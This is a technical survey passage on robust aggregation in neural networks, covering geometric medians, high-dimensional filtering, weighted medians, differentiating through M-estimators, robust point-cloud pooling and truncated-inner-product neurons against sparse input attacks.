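Suppose the inputs are (1,0), (−1,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), and an attacker changes the last one to (0,−100). The mean moves from the origin to (0,−24.75). The geometric median stays at the origin because each input pulls with strength 1 at any distance, so the four pulls still cancel there. Starting from the mean, Weiszfeld's algorithm moves the second coordinate from −24.75 to −9.71, −3.28, −0.97, −0.26 and −0.08 in five rounds. As with the median of numbers, if the estimate lands on an input, its weight becomes infinite. Bonnet-Weill, Tacchi-Bénard and Zaupa (2026), in *Quadratically Regularized Medians in Metric and Wasserstein Spaces*, note that the problem can be ill-conditioned when the geometric median is itself an input.

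The medoid solves the same minimisation but, in the definition of Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025), in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces*, searches only among the inputs. Its output is therefore always a real input, though finding it directly takes the distances between all pairs. In the triangle example the three points tie. (Some graph networks use a smoothed version, the Soft Medoid.)

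### Finite errors that grow with dimension

The geometric median and the coordinate-wise median both have a breakdown point of about one half, so a minority of bad inputs can move them only a finite distance, though that distance may be large. Bonnet-Weill and colleagues cite a result that, for any factor $k$, there are sets of inputs where a single attacker can bring the geometric median $k$ times closer to their original input by changing only that input.

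Nienkötter and colleagues give a bound on the damage. If an attacker replaces $k$ of $n$ inputs, with $k$ below $n/2$, the geometric median moves by at most

$$\frac{4}{n-2k}\sum_{i\ \text{good}}\lVert x_i-\bar x\rVert ,$$

where $\bar x$ is the geometric median of the good inputs alone. The positions of the bad inputs don't appear in the bound. With 10 of 100 inputs replaced, it equals 4.5 times the average distance of a good input from $\bar x$. That distance is the catch, because it grows with the number of coordinates.

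Suppose the good inputs are normally distributed in $d$ dimensions, with variance 1 in every direction. A typical good input then lies about $\sqrt d$ from the centre, because its squared distance is the sum of $d$ squared coordinates that average 1 each. An attacker who controls 10 percent of the inputs can place them far out in every coordinate. Each coordinate of the coordinate-wise median then moves by 0.14, the worst-case bias from the previous section, so the total error is $0.14\sqrt d$, which is 1.4 for 100 coordinates and 14 for 10,000.

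The geometric median does little better. Each input pulls the estimate toward itself with strength 1. The bad inputs all pull in the direction the attacker chose, but the good inputs lie about $\sqrt d$ away in random directions, so their pulls mostly cancel. If the estimate is at distance $\delta$ from the centre, each good input pulls it back toward the centre with an average strength of only about $\delta/\sqrt d$. With 10 percent bad inputs, the pulls balance when $0.9\,\delta/\sqrt d=0.1$, so the error is about $0.11\sqrt d$.

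For a corrupted share $\epsilon$, Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, give a worst-case error of order $\epsilon\sqrt d$ for both medians, even with unlimited data. This error stays constant relative to the distance of a typical good input from the mean, which also grows like $\sqrt d$. But the next layer usually takes dot products, so its output depends on the error along particular directions. Along any single direction, the good inputs have a standard deviation of 1 regardless of $d$, while the estimate may be off by 14.

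The error need not grow with the dimension $d$. No estimator can guarantee an error below order $\epsilon$, but some reach that order in any number of dimensions. One such estimator takes medians along a huge set of directions and finds a point consistent with all of them. Its running time grows exponentially with $d$, so it is too slow to use in a layer.

### Filtering by direction

*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath, Kane, Li, Moitra and Stewart, 2016) gave an efficient method, and Lai, Rao and Vempala found another at about the same time. Both methods look for a direction in which the data vary too much.

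Suppose $d = 100$ and an attacker puts 10 percent of the inputs at one point, 10 units from the centre. A typical good input is also about 10 units from the centre, so distance alone doesn't reveal the bad ones. The bad inputs shift the mean by 1, but they also raise the variance along the line from the centre to that point from 1 to 9.9. The attacker can't avoid raising the variance, because to shift the mean by $\delta$, a share $\epsilon$ of the inputs must lie on average $\delta/\epsilon$ from the centre in the direction of the shift. This contributes at least $\delta^2/\epsilon$ to the variance about the centre in that direction.

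The filter of Diakonikolas and colleagues uses this as follows.

1. Discard any vector much further than $\sqrt d$ from the coordinate-wise median.
2. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the remaining vectors. The matrix's top eigenvector is the direction in which they vary most, and its largest eigenvalue is the variance in that direction.
3. If that variance is close to 1, return the mean.
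4. Otherwise, project every vector onto that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are many more vectors than the normal distribution predicts, and remove them.
5. Go back to step 2.

Some of the removed vectors will be good, but Diakonikolas and Kane show that one can choose the cutoff so that at least two thirds are bad. Bad vectors that point in scattered directions may survive, but they do little harm because their effects on the mean largely cancel. The final error is of order $\epsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\epsilon)}$ and does not depend on $d$. The method of Lai, Rao and Vempala also starts by removing extreme vectors. It then uses the mean as its estimate in the half of the directions with the least variance, and repeats the procedure on the other half. Its error has an extra factor of $\sqrt{\log d}$.

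These guarantees need on the order of $d/\epsilon^2$ inputs, and layers have far fewer. The image classifier ResNet-50, for example, ends by averaging 49 vectors of 2,048 coordinates each. With 10 percent contamination, $d/\epsilon^2$ is about 205,000 before any constant factor.

The filter can do worse than the plain mean when it has too few inputs. Anderson and Phillips drew normally distributed vectors with 500 coordinates, corrupted 10 percent of them, and measured each estimate's distance from the true mean, averaged over five runs.

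| Estimator | 500 vectors | 200 vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.47 | 2.74 |
| Original filter | 13.49 | 17.06 |
| Filter with corrected threshold | 1.07 | 1.69 |

The original filter's code, from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017), accepts a largest variance of up to $1+3\epsilon\log(1/\epsilon)$, or 1.69 here. But when there are as many coordinates as vectors, even clean data show a variance of about 4 in some direction, purely by chance. The filter therefore goes on discarding good vectors after the bad ones have gone. Anderson and Phillips raised the threshold to

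$$\Big(1+\sqrt{d/n}+\frac{t}{\sqrt n}\Big)^2,\qquad t=10 .$$

The mean of the good vectors alone would have an error of about 1.05 with 500 vectors and 1.67 with 200. The corrected filter nearly matches these errors, so almost all its remaining error is sampling noise.

Using this filter inside a layer would still be difficult. Anderson and Phillips derived its threshold for data with at most 16 times as many coordinates as vectors, but ResNet-50's pooling layer has 42 times as many. The filter also assumes that the good inputs are roughly normal with a known covariance, which a layer's activations rarely satisfy. When the overall scale was unknown, Anderson and Phillips estimated it from all the data, because an existing robust estimate was often too low and made the filter discard inputs continually.

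### How far the good inputs spread

Distributed training needs guarantees that hold for any vectors, normal or otherwise. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced the condition that the first section described in words, and Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum*, still use it to compare aggregators. An aggregator $F$ is $(f,\kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors and any set $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

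$$\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar x_S\rVert^2\le\frac{\kappa}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar x_S\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\bar x_S$ is the mean of the vectors in $S$, which stands for the unknown good inputs. The table gives the constants, with $r=f/(n-2f)$.

| Aggregator | Proven $\kappa$ | With 10% bad inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean, $f$ from each end | $6r(1+r)$ | 0.84 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 5.06 |
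| Geometric median | $4(1+r)^2$ | 5.06 |
| Krum | $6(1+r)$ | 6.75 |
| Lower limit for any aggregator | $r$ | 0.125 |

Krum, which is related to the medoid, returns the input with the smallest sum of squared distances to its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, counting itself. The trimmed mean's constant $\kappa$ shrinks to zero with $f$, because at $f=0$ nothing is trimmed and the result is the ordinary mean. The constants of the other three stay above a fixed value, since a median or a single input can differ from the mean even on clean data. Allouah and colleagues fix this by replacing each vector with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours before aggregating, which brings $\kappa$ down to order $f/n$.

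None of these constants depends on $d$, but the spread on the right-hand side does, because it is the total variance over all coordinates. For the normal vectors above, that total is $d$. With 100 coordinates and 10 percent bad inputs, the bound on the trimmed mean's error is $\sqrt{84}$, or about 9.2. The filter's guarantee depends instead on the largest variance in any single direction, so it can avoid the factor $\sqrt d$.

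Unlike the breakdown point, the condition limits the size of the error. Some error is unavoidable when the good inputs vary, and the lower limit in the table comes from an example. Suppose nine inputs are 0 and one is 1, and one of the ten is bad. If the good inputs are the nine zeros, their spread is zero and the aggregator has to return 0. If the bad input is one of the zeros, the good mean is 1/9, but the aggregator still returns 0 because the ten inputs are the same.

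An attacker can also exploit the spread of the good inputs with moderate values. In the first section's list of seven numbers, replacing a 1.0 with 1.2, the largest good value, moves the trimmed mean exactly as far as replacing it with 50, but a test for extreme values would not flag the 1.2.

A small error can change the predicted class when the two most likely classes are nearly tied. In an example from *Robust Federated Inference*, several models vote by averaging their class probabilities. If the good average is (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and the aggregator returns (0.49, 0.50, 0.01), the error is only 0.014 but the predicted class changes. The paper's guarantee therefore depends on the margin between the two most likely classes as well as on the spread.

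### When inputs carry weights

Attention layers and many graph layers compute weighted means. The weighted geometric median minimises $\sum_i w_i\lVert y-x_i\rVert$, and the coordinate-wise median has a similar weighted version. What counts for breakdown is then the share of the total weight that the attacker controls. If the weights add up to 1, the breakdown point of the weighted geometric median is

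$$\min\Big\{\sum_{j\in J}w_j:\ \sum_{j\in J}w_j\ge\tfrac12\Big\},$$

where $J$ ranges over sets of inputs. *Wasserstein medians* (2023) proves this for medians of probability distributions. For single numbers, *Robust Scale Estimation in Additive Noise via Weighted Order Statistics* (2026) states the corresponding fact, that a weighted median stays bounded while the corrupted inputs hold less than half the weight.

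Suppose five inputs have weights 0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. An attacker who controls only the first can move the weighted median anywhere, but one who controls the other four cannot, because they hold only 0.4 of the weight. Weights that improve precision on clean data may therefore make the estimator easier to break. *Weighted M-estimators for multivariate clustered data* (2014) chose weights to maximise efficiency and found that the breakdown points of the weighted geometric median and a weighted Huber estimator fell far below 50 percent of the inputs. In attention, the attacker's share of the weight must include any that a bad token gains through its key.

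Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, extended the $(f,\kappa)$ condition to weighted inputs by replacing the bad share of the inputs with the bad share of the weight, $\lambda$. Apart from a numerical factor, the constant for both weighted medians is

$$\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\Big)^2 ,$$

which is 1.27 for $\lambda=0.1$, 9 for $\lambda=0.4$ and 30 for $\lambda=0.45$. The guarantee has become very weak well before the attacker holds half the weight.

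Bonnet-Weill and colleagues propose a geometric median that bad inputs cannot move arbitrarily far, even when they hold most of the weight. They add a penalty $\lVert y-x_0\rVert^2/L$ for moving the output $y$ away from a fixed anchor point $x_0$. Each input's pull on the output is at most its weight, while the pull towards the anchor grows with distance, so bad inputs with total weight $W$ can move the output by at most $LW$ in any number of dimensions. The drawback is that the output always stays within $L/2$ of the anchor, even if all the good inputs lie further away.

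## How can a network be trained through a robust estimator?

Networks are trained by gradient descent, with backpropagation computing the gradients. It starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output and works backwards, multiplying by the derivative of each layer in turn. Training through a robust layer therefore requires the derivative of the layer's output with respect to each input, which we can call that input's share of the training signal. In a mean of $n$ inputs, every share is $1/n$.

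Most M-estimators have no formula to differentiate, but the condition that the pulls cancel, $\sum_i\psi(x_i-\hat\mu)=0$, is enough. If $x_j$ rises by a tiny amount $dx$, its pull changes by $\psi'(x_j-\hat\mu)\,dx$. The estimate then moves by some $d\mu$, which changes the sum of the pulls by $-d\mu\sum_i\psi'(x_i-\hat\mu)$. The pulls cancel again when these two changes add up to zero, so

$$\frac{\partial\hat\mu}{\partial x_j}=\frac{\psi'(x_j-\hat\mu)}{\sum_{i=1}^n\psi'(x_i-\hat\mu)}.$$

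Implicit differentiation gives the derivative of the estimate with respect to each input. It is the penalty's second derivative at that input's distance from the estimate, divided by the sum of the second derivatives over all inputs. *Deep Declarative Networks* gives the general result for a layer that outputs the value $y$ of $u$ that minimizes a smooth function $f(x,u)$. The derivative of $y$ with respect to $x$ is $-H^{-1}B$, where $H$ is the second derivative of $f$ with respect to $u$ and $B$ is the mixed derivative with respect to $x$ and $u$, both evaluated at $u=y$. This derivative doesn't depend on how the solver reached $y$, so the solver may sort, restart or take steps that have no derivative.

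For the numbers 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50, Huber's estimator with a threshold of 0.5 gives 1.083. The first six numbers lie within the threshold of the estimate, where the second derivative of the loss is 1, and the 50 lies beyond it, where the second derivative is 0. Each of the six therefore gets 1/6 of the gradient and the 50 gets none. Raising the 1.2 to 1.26 raises the estimate by 0.01, while raising the 50 to 51 changes nothing. The 50 still holds the estimate 0.083 above the mean of the other six, but its pull stays at 0.5 however far away it lies.

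Under Welsch's penalty a share can be negative. The penalty's second derivative is proportional to $(1-z^2/k^2)\,e^{-z^2/2k^2}$, which is negative when the distance $z$ exceeds the threshold $k$. If the seventh number is 1.8 instead of 50 and $k=0.5$, the estimate is 1.045 and the 1.8 has a share of −0.08. Moving it further away weakens its pull, so the estimate moves back towards the other six, whose shares add up to 1.08. When a higher output would reduce the loss, gradient descent therefore lowers the 1.8, bringing it closer to the rest. Holding the final IRLS weights constant and differentiating the weighted mean would give the 1.8 a share of +0.05, which has the wrong sign.

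These shares assume a fixed threshold. If the threshold is a multiple of the MAD, an input can also affect the output by changing the MAD, which adds a term to the derivative. For Huber's penalty, that term is zero when equal numbers of inputs lie beyond the threshold on each side, which is unlikely when an attacker puts all the bad values on one side.

For vectors, each input's share is a matrix. *Exploiting Problem Structure in Deep Declarative Networks* (Gould, Campbell and colleagues, 2022) derives it for penalties on the distance $z$ between an input and the output. If an input moves directly towards or away from the output, its effect depends on the penalty's second derivative $\phi''(z)$, as with single numbers. If it moves sideways, its effect depends on $\phi'(z)/z$, the IRLS weight, so a distant vector can keep a small share. For example, the previous section's inputs (1,0), (−1,0),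 (0,1) and (0,−100) have their geometric median at the origin. Moving the last one further down doesn't change the median, but moving it sideways by 1 shifts the median sideways by about 0.01.

Computing these matrices one by one would mean storing 206 million numbers per image for ResNet-50's pooling layer, which takes 49 vectors of 2,048 coordinates. Gould and colleagues instead solve one linear system with $H$, which is the same for all inputs, and then get each input's gradient from a dot product. Besides the 4 million entries of $H$, this only requires storing arrays the size of the input, about 100,000 numbers each.

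### Unrolling and trimming

One can also differentiate through the solver, which is called unrolling. Each round of IRLS is an ordinary formula, so if the number of rounds is fixed, automatic differentiation can work backwards through all of them. Unrolling has to store the intermediate results of every round, whereas implicit differentiation needs only the final estimate. However, Gould and colleagues warn that a poor implementation of implicit differentiation may be slower and use more memory than unrolling.

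Unrolling and the implicit formula agree when IRLS has converged but can differ widely when it has not. On the seven numbers including the 50, one Huber round from the median gives 1.083, and unrolling gives each good number a share of about 1/6. One round from the mean gives 2.33, and unrolling then gives the outlier a share of 0.027, which is the correct derivative of a poor estimate. The implicit formula becomes 0/0 at 2.33 because no input lies within 0.5 of it.

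The derivative of a trimmed mean is much simpler. As long as the sorted order doesn't change, the trimmed mean is the average of the inputs it keeps. With one value trimmed from each end, the five kept numbers each get a 1/5 share of the gradient, and the 0.8 and the 50 get 0. For the median of seven numbers, the middle one gets a share of 1 and the others get 0. At a tie the derivative isn't unique, but any split of the share among the tied inputs is valid.

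### Soft sorting

Replacing the sort with a smooth approximation lets more inputs receive a gradient. *Differentiable Ranks and Sorting using Optimal Transport* (2019) notes that trimmed estimators use sorting to handle outliers, and offers a smooth version of it. *SoftSort* (2020) replaces the $r$-th largest value with a weighted mean of all inputs. To get the weights, it divides each input's distance from the exact $r$-th largest value by a temperature $\tau$, then applies a softmax to the negatives of the results. For the median of the seven numbers with $\tau=0.1$, the two 1.0s get a weight of 0.33 each, the 0.9 and 1.1 get 0.12 each, and the 50 gets almost none. The output is 1.0.

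Smoothing can also undo the robustness, as the soft sort in *Fast Differentiable Sorting and Ranking* (Blondel, Teboul and colleagues, 2020) shows. Among all weighted averages of the reorderings of the inputs, the soft sort is the one closest to $(n,n-1,\dots,1)/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of smoothing. Each of these averages has the same total as the inputs, so lowering the largest value raises others. With $\varepsilon=1$ the seven numbers become 11, 10, 9, 8, 7, 6 and 5. Dropping the 11 and the 5 and averaging the rest gives 8.0, the same as the contaminated mean.

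The soft sort equals the exact sort if $\varepsilon$ is at most one divided by the largest gap between neighbouring values, or 1/48.8 here. A larger outlier requires a smaller $\varepsilon$ to keep the two equal. For any fixed $\varepsilon$, one sufficiently large input turns the soft trimmed mean into the ordinary mean, so its breakdown point is only 1/7.

Blondel and colleagues applied their operator to training losses, dropping the largest ones before averaging. Exact sorting worked well on all their datasets, and smoothing helped slightly in some cases with few outliers. On one housing dataset, cross-validation chose a smoothing strength $\varepsilon$ above 1,000 when fewer than 20 percent of the labels were corrupted, and below 0.001 when more were. Smoothing matters more for ranks, because they stay constant until two inputs change places, so their derivative is zero wherever it exists.

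Soft selection avoids the leak by smoothing the decision to keep each input instead of the sorted values. *LapSum* (2025) passes each score through a smooth step function and positions the step so that the weights add up to the number of inputs to keep. Suppose the scores are distances from the median and the layer keeps six of the seven numbers. The step then lies far from the scores of both the good numbers and the 50, so the good numbers get weights very close to 1, the 50 gets a weight very close to 0, and the weighted mean is 1.0. *Fast LapSum* (2026) notes that a faster alternative, DFTopK, puts the step midway between the last score it keeps and the first it drops. The gradient through the step's position then reaches only those two inputs.

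Softmax weights based on distance need a robust centre. In *Anisotropic Pooling for LUT-realizable CNN Image Restoration*, Zhang and Wu (2025) combine four predictions of the same pixels with weights that fall with distance from their mean, a method they call generalized median pooling. In their example, one of the four predictions is 56, which pulls the mean down to 108, while their method gives 132.5 against a target of 130. But bad inputs also shift the mean used to measure distance. If two of the original seven numbers, both 1.0, become 50 and 9, the mean is 9.14, right next to the 9. With a temperature of 1, the output is then 8.99, compared with a median of 1.1.

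### Starting points and inputs without a signal

The implicit formula describes small changes around one solution, so it misses jumps between solutions. In the earlier example with three 1s, three 2s and a middle input of 1.49, the truncated quadratic gives the middle input a share of 1/4. The formula predicts that raising this input by 0.02 will raise the output by 0.005, but the output jumps by 0.75. Training could push the input back and forth across the point where the output jumps. *Deep Declarative Networks* gives an artificial example in which the layer may return either $1+x$ or $1-x$. The derivatives are +1 and −1, so a solver that switches between the two answers pushes training in opposite directions.

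The paper therefore recommends choosing among solutions consistently, and the backward pass must use the same solution as the forward pass. For Welsch's penalty and the truncated quadratic, the solver runs from both the mean and the median and keeps the result with the lower total penalty. *Robust Vector Pooling*, a code notebook for the same software, also starts the solver from up to ten randomly chosen inputs.

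The formula also fails when a whole interval of values minimizes the total Huber penalty. For the inputs 0 and 2 with a threshold of 0.5, that interval runs from 0.5 to 1.5. Inside it, the penalty's second derivative is zero for both inputs, so the formula gives 0/0. The code in *Embed optimization problems inside of neural networks* then sets the gradient to zero, even though raising both inputs by 0.1 would raise the whole interval by 0.1. The pseudo-Huber penalty, $\alpha^2\big(\sqrt{1+(z/\alpha)^2}-1\big)$, avoids the problem because its second derivative is positive everywhere, which makes the minimum unique. With this penalty, the derivative of the output with respect to each of the two inputs is 1/2.

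An ordinary input can also receive no gradient. The tutorial trains four numbers, 0.5, −0.2, −1.0 and −5, so that their Huber average with threshold 1 moves to zero. The average starts at −0.6. The −5 is clearly an outlier, but the 0.5 is also more than 1 away from the average, so only −0.2 and −1.0 receive a gradient at first. The first training step raises the average to about −0.49, which brings the 0.5 within the threshold. From then on the 0.5 receives a gradient too, but the −5 never does.

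*Robust Vector Pooling* runs a similar test on ten points in a plane, two of them outliers. With the squared penalty, training moves all ten. With the pseudo-Huber and Welsch penalties it moves the inliers and leaves the outliers almost where they were. The notebook suggests that this could be useful, because only inliers would then influence the network's weights. The drawback is that a useful input which the network places far from the rest gets little or no correction through that layer. (Zero gradients can also mislead an attacker who relies on them.)

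### Robust pooling on point clouds

*Deep Declarative Networks* tested trained robust pooling on ModelNet40, a collection of computer-designed objects in 40 categories. The network was PointNet, which takes an object as a list of points in space, here 2,048. It applies the same small network to every point, then combines the resulting feature vectors coordinate by coordinate with max pooling. The experiment replaced max pooling with pooling based on each of five penalties, including the squared penalty, which gives the average. All thresholds were 1. The network was trained on clean objects and tested on objects with some points replaced by random points from the unit ball. The table gives the percentage of objects each version classified correctly.

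| Outliers at test | Max | Average | Pseudo-Huber | Huber | Welsch | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.4 | 84.7 | 84.7 | 86.3 | 86.1 | 85.4 |
| 1% | 32.6 | 84.9 | 84.7 | 86.4 | 86.2 | 85.3 |
| 10% | 6.5 | 83.9 | 84.6 | 85.3 | 86.0 | 85.9 |
| 20% | 6.0 | 79.6 | 82.8 | 81.1 | 84.7 | 84.9 |
| 30% | 5.6 | 70.9 | 74.2 | 72.2 | 77.6 | 83.2 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 32.9 | 36.0 | 34.6 | 44.1 | 57.9 |

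Max pooling does best on clean objects, but its performance collapses when only about 20 of the 2,048 points are wrong. Robust statistics accounts for little of the recovery at 10 percent outliers, because the plain average already scores 83.9 and the best robust penalty adds only 2.1 points. The penalties matter more from 20 percent upwards. The truncated quadratic leads the average by 12 points at 30 percent and by 25 points at 50 percent. Huber's penalty stays close to the average, which suggests that the gain comes from removing distant inputs rather than limiting their influence.

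Average pooling does well partly because max pooling is a poor choice for noisy data. *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* (2025) proves that under normally distributed noise the error of average pooling has mean zero, while max pooling is biased upwards. For four equal values with noise of standard deviation 1, the expected maximum is 1.03 too high, while the average has a standard deviation of 0.5.

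The test was also mild. Every outlier came from the ball that contains the objects, which limited the features it could produce, and nobody chose the points to do harm. A single extreme input can move an average arbitrarily far, but this experiment had no inputs as extreme as a 50 among values near 1. Training on outliers also removed most of the robust layers' advantage over averaging. When half the points were outliers in both training and testing, the average scored 84.0%, Welsch's penalty 84.3%, the truncated quadratic 83.9% and max pooling 72.0%.

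### Pooling by the mode

A redescending M-estimator looks for the densest cluster of inputs. Mukhaimar, Tennakoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Pooling Through The Data Mode*, search for that cluster directly, one feature coordinate at a time. Their first method follows RANSAC, a standard technique for fitting models to data with outliers. It takes some of the inputs as candidates, counts how many inputs lie within a threshold of each, and returns the candidate with the highest count. On the seven numbers with their threshold of 0.143, the candidates 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 each have a count of four, including themselves, and 50 has a count of one. Their second method divides the range from −10 to 10 into 70 bins and picks the one with the most inputs.

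One training epoch took 9 seconds with the histogram, 11 seconds with max pooling, 15 minutes with the truncated quadratic and an hour with RANSAC. On clean ModelNet40 objects, the histogram and the truncated quadratic both scored 84%, and max pooling scored 87%. With 50% outliers, the histogram scored 70%, RANSAC about 60% and the truncated quadratic 40%. Mukhaimar and colleagues suspect that the truncated quadratic did worse because its solver got stuck in local minima. The outlier test added points from a cube instead of replacing existing points, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table above.

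Results were less favourable with real clutter. ScanObjectNN contains scans of real objects with points from the background and nearby objects. Mukhaimar and colleagues trained on the objects alone and added background points at test time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test input | Max | Histogram | RANSAC | Truncated quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 84 | 80 | 75 | 76 |
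| 200 background points added | 75 | 79 | 73 | 73 |
| 400 background points added | 74 | 77 | 70 | 66 |
| All background points | 73 | 70 | 63 | 58 |

The histogram scored highest with up to 400 background points, but max pooling scored highest with all of them. The truncated quadratic did worse than max pooling in every row of the table. Background points lie on surfaces, so their features may form clusters of their own, which are harder to reject than scattered outliers. That can't be the whole explanation, because with two artificial surfaces totaling 400 points placed near each ModelNet40 object, the truncated quadratic scored 71% and max pooling 57%. All the mode-based methods also require the user to set a threshold or bin width.

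### Newer pooling layers

Several recent methods leave the averaging rule alone and change the inputs, the weights or the training. *Point-Selection Fine-Tuning Framework for Robust Point Cloud Classification* (2026) uses max pooling to find likely outliers. It counts the feature coordinates in which each point has the largest value, since earlier work found that highly influential points are more likely to be outliers. It then keeps the points with the lowest counts, and the number it keeps depends on how evenly the maxima are spread across the points. On a clean object, though, the points with the highest counts are real and determine the classification, so a wrong cutoff would discard useful information.

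*Robust Noise Attenuation via Adaptive Pooling of Transformer Outputs* (2025) learns softmax weights that should favour useful vectors over noise. It bounds the difference from an ideal weighting that ignores the noise. The bound depends on the gap between the scores of useful and noisy vectors, and an attacker who can raise the score of a bad vector can close that gap.

*Distributionally Robust Set Representation Learning Under Inference-Time Element Corruption* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an existing encoder that projects the elements of a set onto many directions, sorts the projections and passes on the sorted values. Sorting alone doesn't protect against corrupted elements here, because no values are trimmed. In the example with seven numbers, the last sorted value changes from 1.2 to 50.

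The protection has to come from training. For each set in the training data, the method finds similar sets, mixes their encodings in the proportions that produce the highest loss, and trains on the mixture. Chen and colleagues report higher accuracy than other set encoders on four tasks with severely corrupted data, and no drop in accuracy on clean data. A mixture of clean encodings can't contain a value more extreme than the clean values themselves, so this training never includes an outlier like the 50.

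## Can a neuron trim its inputs or take their median?

Average pooling combines readings of the same feature at different places, whereas a neuron adds up products that are different pieces of evidence. One product may come from a pixel in the corner of an image and another from the centre, and their total is the useful quantity. Since the products do not estimate a common quantity, an extreme one may be an error or the signal itself.

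Suppose one neuron's seven weight-input products are all 1 and another's are six 0s and a 7. Both sums are 7. Dropping the largest and smallest products leaves a sum of 5 for the first neuron and 0 for the second. Seven times the median gives 7 and 0. Both estimators remove the second neuron's feature, which is present in only one input, because they treat a genuine 7 the same way as a 7 that an attacker put there.

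Robust aggregation therefore works in a neuron only if the neuron's weights spread the evidence over many inputs. One approach is to train the weights with trimming already in place. Another is to take a network trained with ordinary sums, replace the sums with something close to a median, and then correct the resulting errors.

### The truncated inner product

Beliaev, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks*, took the first route. Their neuron sorts its $d$ products $u_i=w_ix_i$, drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest, and adds up the rest:

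$$\langle w,x\rangle_k=\sum_{i=k+1}^{d-k}u_{(i)}.$$

This is the trimmed mean without the division, and $k$ equals the number of inputs that the attacker may change. The neuron adds its offset after trimming. On the seven numbers from the first section, with $k=1$, the clean truncated sum is 5.0 and the sum with the 50 is 5.2. (The ordinary clean sum is 7.0. The difference does no harm if the network trains with the truncation in place.)

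If $x'$ differs from $x$ in at most $k$ inputs, the truncated sum of $x'$ differs from the ordinary sum of $x$ by at most $8k\max_i|w_ix_i|$. A product is bad if its input was changed and good otherwise. A bad product that survives the trimming has $k$ products ranked above it and $k$ below. At most $k-1$ of the others are bad, so it lies between two good products, and its absolute value is at most $\max_i|w_ix_i|$. The two sums differ only by the surviving bad products, the original products of the changed inputs, and the good products that the trimming removed. These are at most $4k$ terms, so the bound holds even with 4 in place of 8.

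The bound does not depend on how large the attacker's values are, but it grows with the largest clean product, so it gives almost no guarantee for a neuron that relies on one big product.

### Two Gaussian classes

Beliaev and colleagues analyse a single truncated neuron that must separate two equally likely classes. Within each class, the inputs are independent and normally distributed. Input $i$ has standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and its mean is $+\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other. The ratio $\nu_i=\mu_i/\sigma_i$ measures how informative input $i$ is about the class. They scale the problem so that $\sum_i\nu_i^2=1$, so the best classifier on clean data is right 84 percent of the time.

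They also derive an attack that no classifier can withstand in this setting. The attacker looks at each input and either leaves it alone or replaces it with a random number, with probabilities that make the input's distribution the same in both classes. No classifier can then do better than guessing. The attacker rarely has to replace a weak input. If there are 10,000 inputs, each with $\nu_i=0.01$, the attacker replaces each one with a probability of about 0.8 percent, or about 80 inputs on average.

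So 80 bad inputs in 10,000 are enough to reverse the decision, although a median breaks down only when about 5,000 are bad. Breakdown is the wrong measure here because the evidence in each input is tiny compared with its noise, and a shift that leaves the estimate well within the range of the good products can still reverse the decision. In this example the number of changes needed grows like $\sqrt d$, so as a share of the inputs it shrinks as $d$ grows.

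The theorem compares the truncated neuron with this limit. Let $k^*(\tau)$ be the largest number of changed inputs at which some classifier still has an error rate of at most $\tau$, and let $k_{\rm trunc}(\tau)$ be the same number for the best truncated neuron. Write both as powers of $d$, so that $k=d^{\alpha}$. Then

$$\alpha^*(\tau)\ \ge\ \alpha_{\rm trunc}(\tau)\ \ge\ \alpha^*(\tau-c_1)-c_2,$$

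where $c_1$ and $c_2$ go to zero as $d$ grows. If the best possible classifier tolerates about $\sqrt d$ changes, the truncated neuron tolerates $d$ to a power that approaches one half.

The convergence is extremely slow. The theorem requires $\tau$ to lie between $0.159+1/\ln d+\sqrt{2/\ln d}$ and $1/2$, which is possible only when $d$ is at least about 7 billion, so it doesn't apply to a layer with 784 inputs. Even at 7 billion inputs, the proof allows the truncated neuron's budget to be more than 8,000 times smaller than the best one, because it loses a factor of $16(\ln d)^2$ that disappears only when we write the budgets as powers of $d$ and compare the exponents. The theorem does show that truncation is the right kind of operation for this problem.

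The proof sets the weights of the most revealing inputs to zero and relies on the many weak ones, because an attacker who can change only a few inputs would overwrite the revealing ones first. A robust neuron has to give up the six 0s and a 7 and look for seven 1s. An earlier algorithm from the same group, FilTrun, removed the vulnerable inputs in a separate step that took a lot of computation. Beliaev and colleagues proved that optimising the weights against the attack makes this step unnecessary, and in practice they use adversarial training to do so.

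Real data are not Gaussian, and adversarial training sees only a finite sample. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for $\ell_0$-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, drop the Gaussian assumption. They compare $\hat w$, the weights with the lowest error on $n$ attacked training examples, with $w^*$, the best possible weights for a truncated neuron. For any distribution of the data, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

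$$L(\hat w)\le L(w^*)+c\sqrt{\frac dn\log\frac{en\big[\binom d{2k}+\binom d2\big]}{d}}+5\sqrt{\frac{2\log(8/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $L$ is the error rate under attack and $c$ is a fixed constant.

A truncated sum is not linear in the weights, so the standard results for linear classifiers don't apply to it. The proof's main trick is to determine the sign of the truncated sum from a finite list of ordinary sums, which the two binomial coefficients count. Comparing every pair of products takes $\binom d2$ sums and shows which products the neuron trims. Another $\binom d{2k}$ sums cover every possible set of remaining products.

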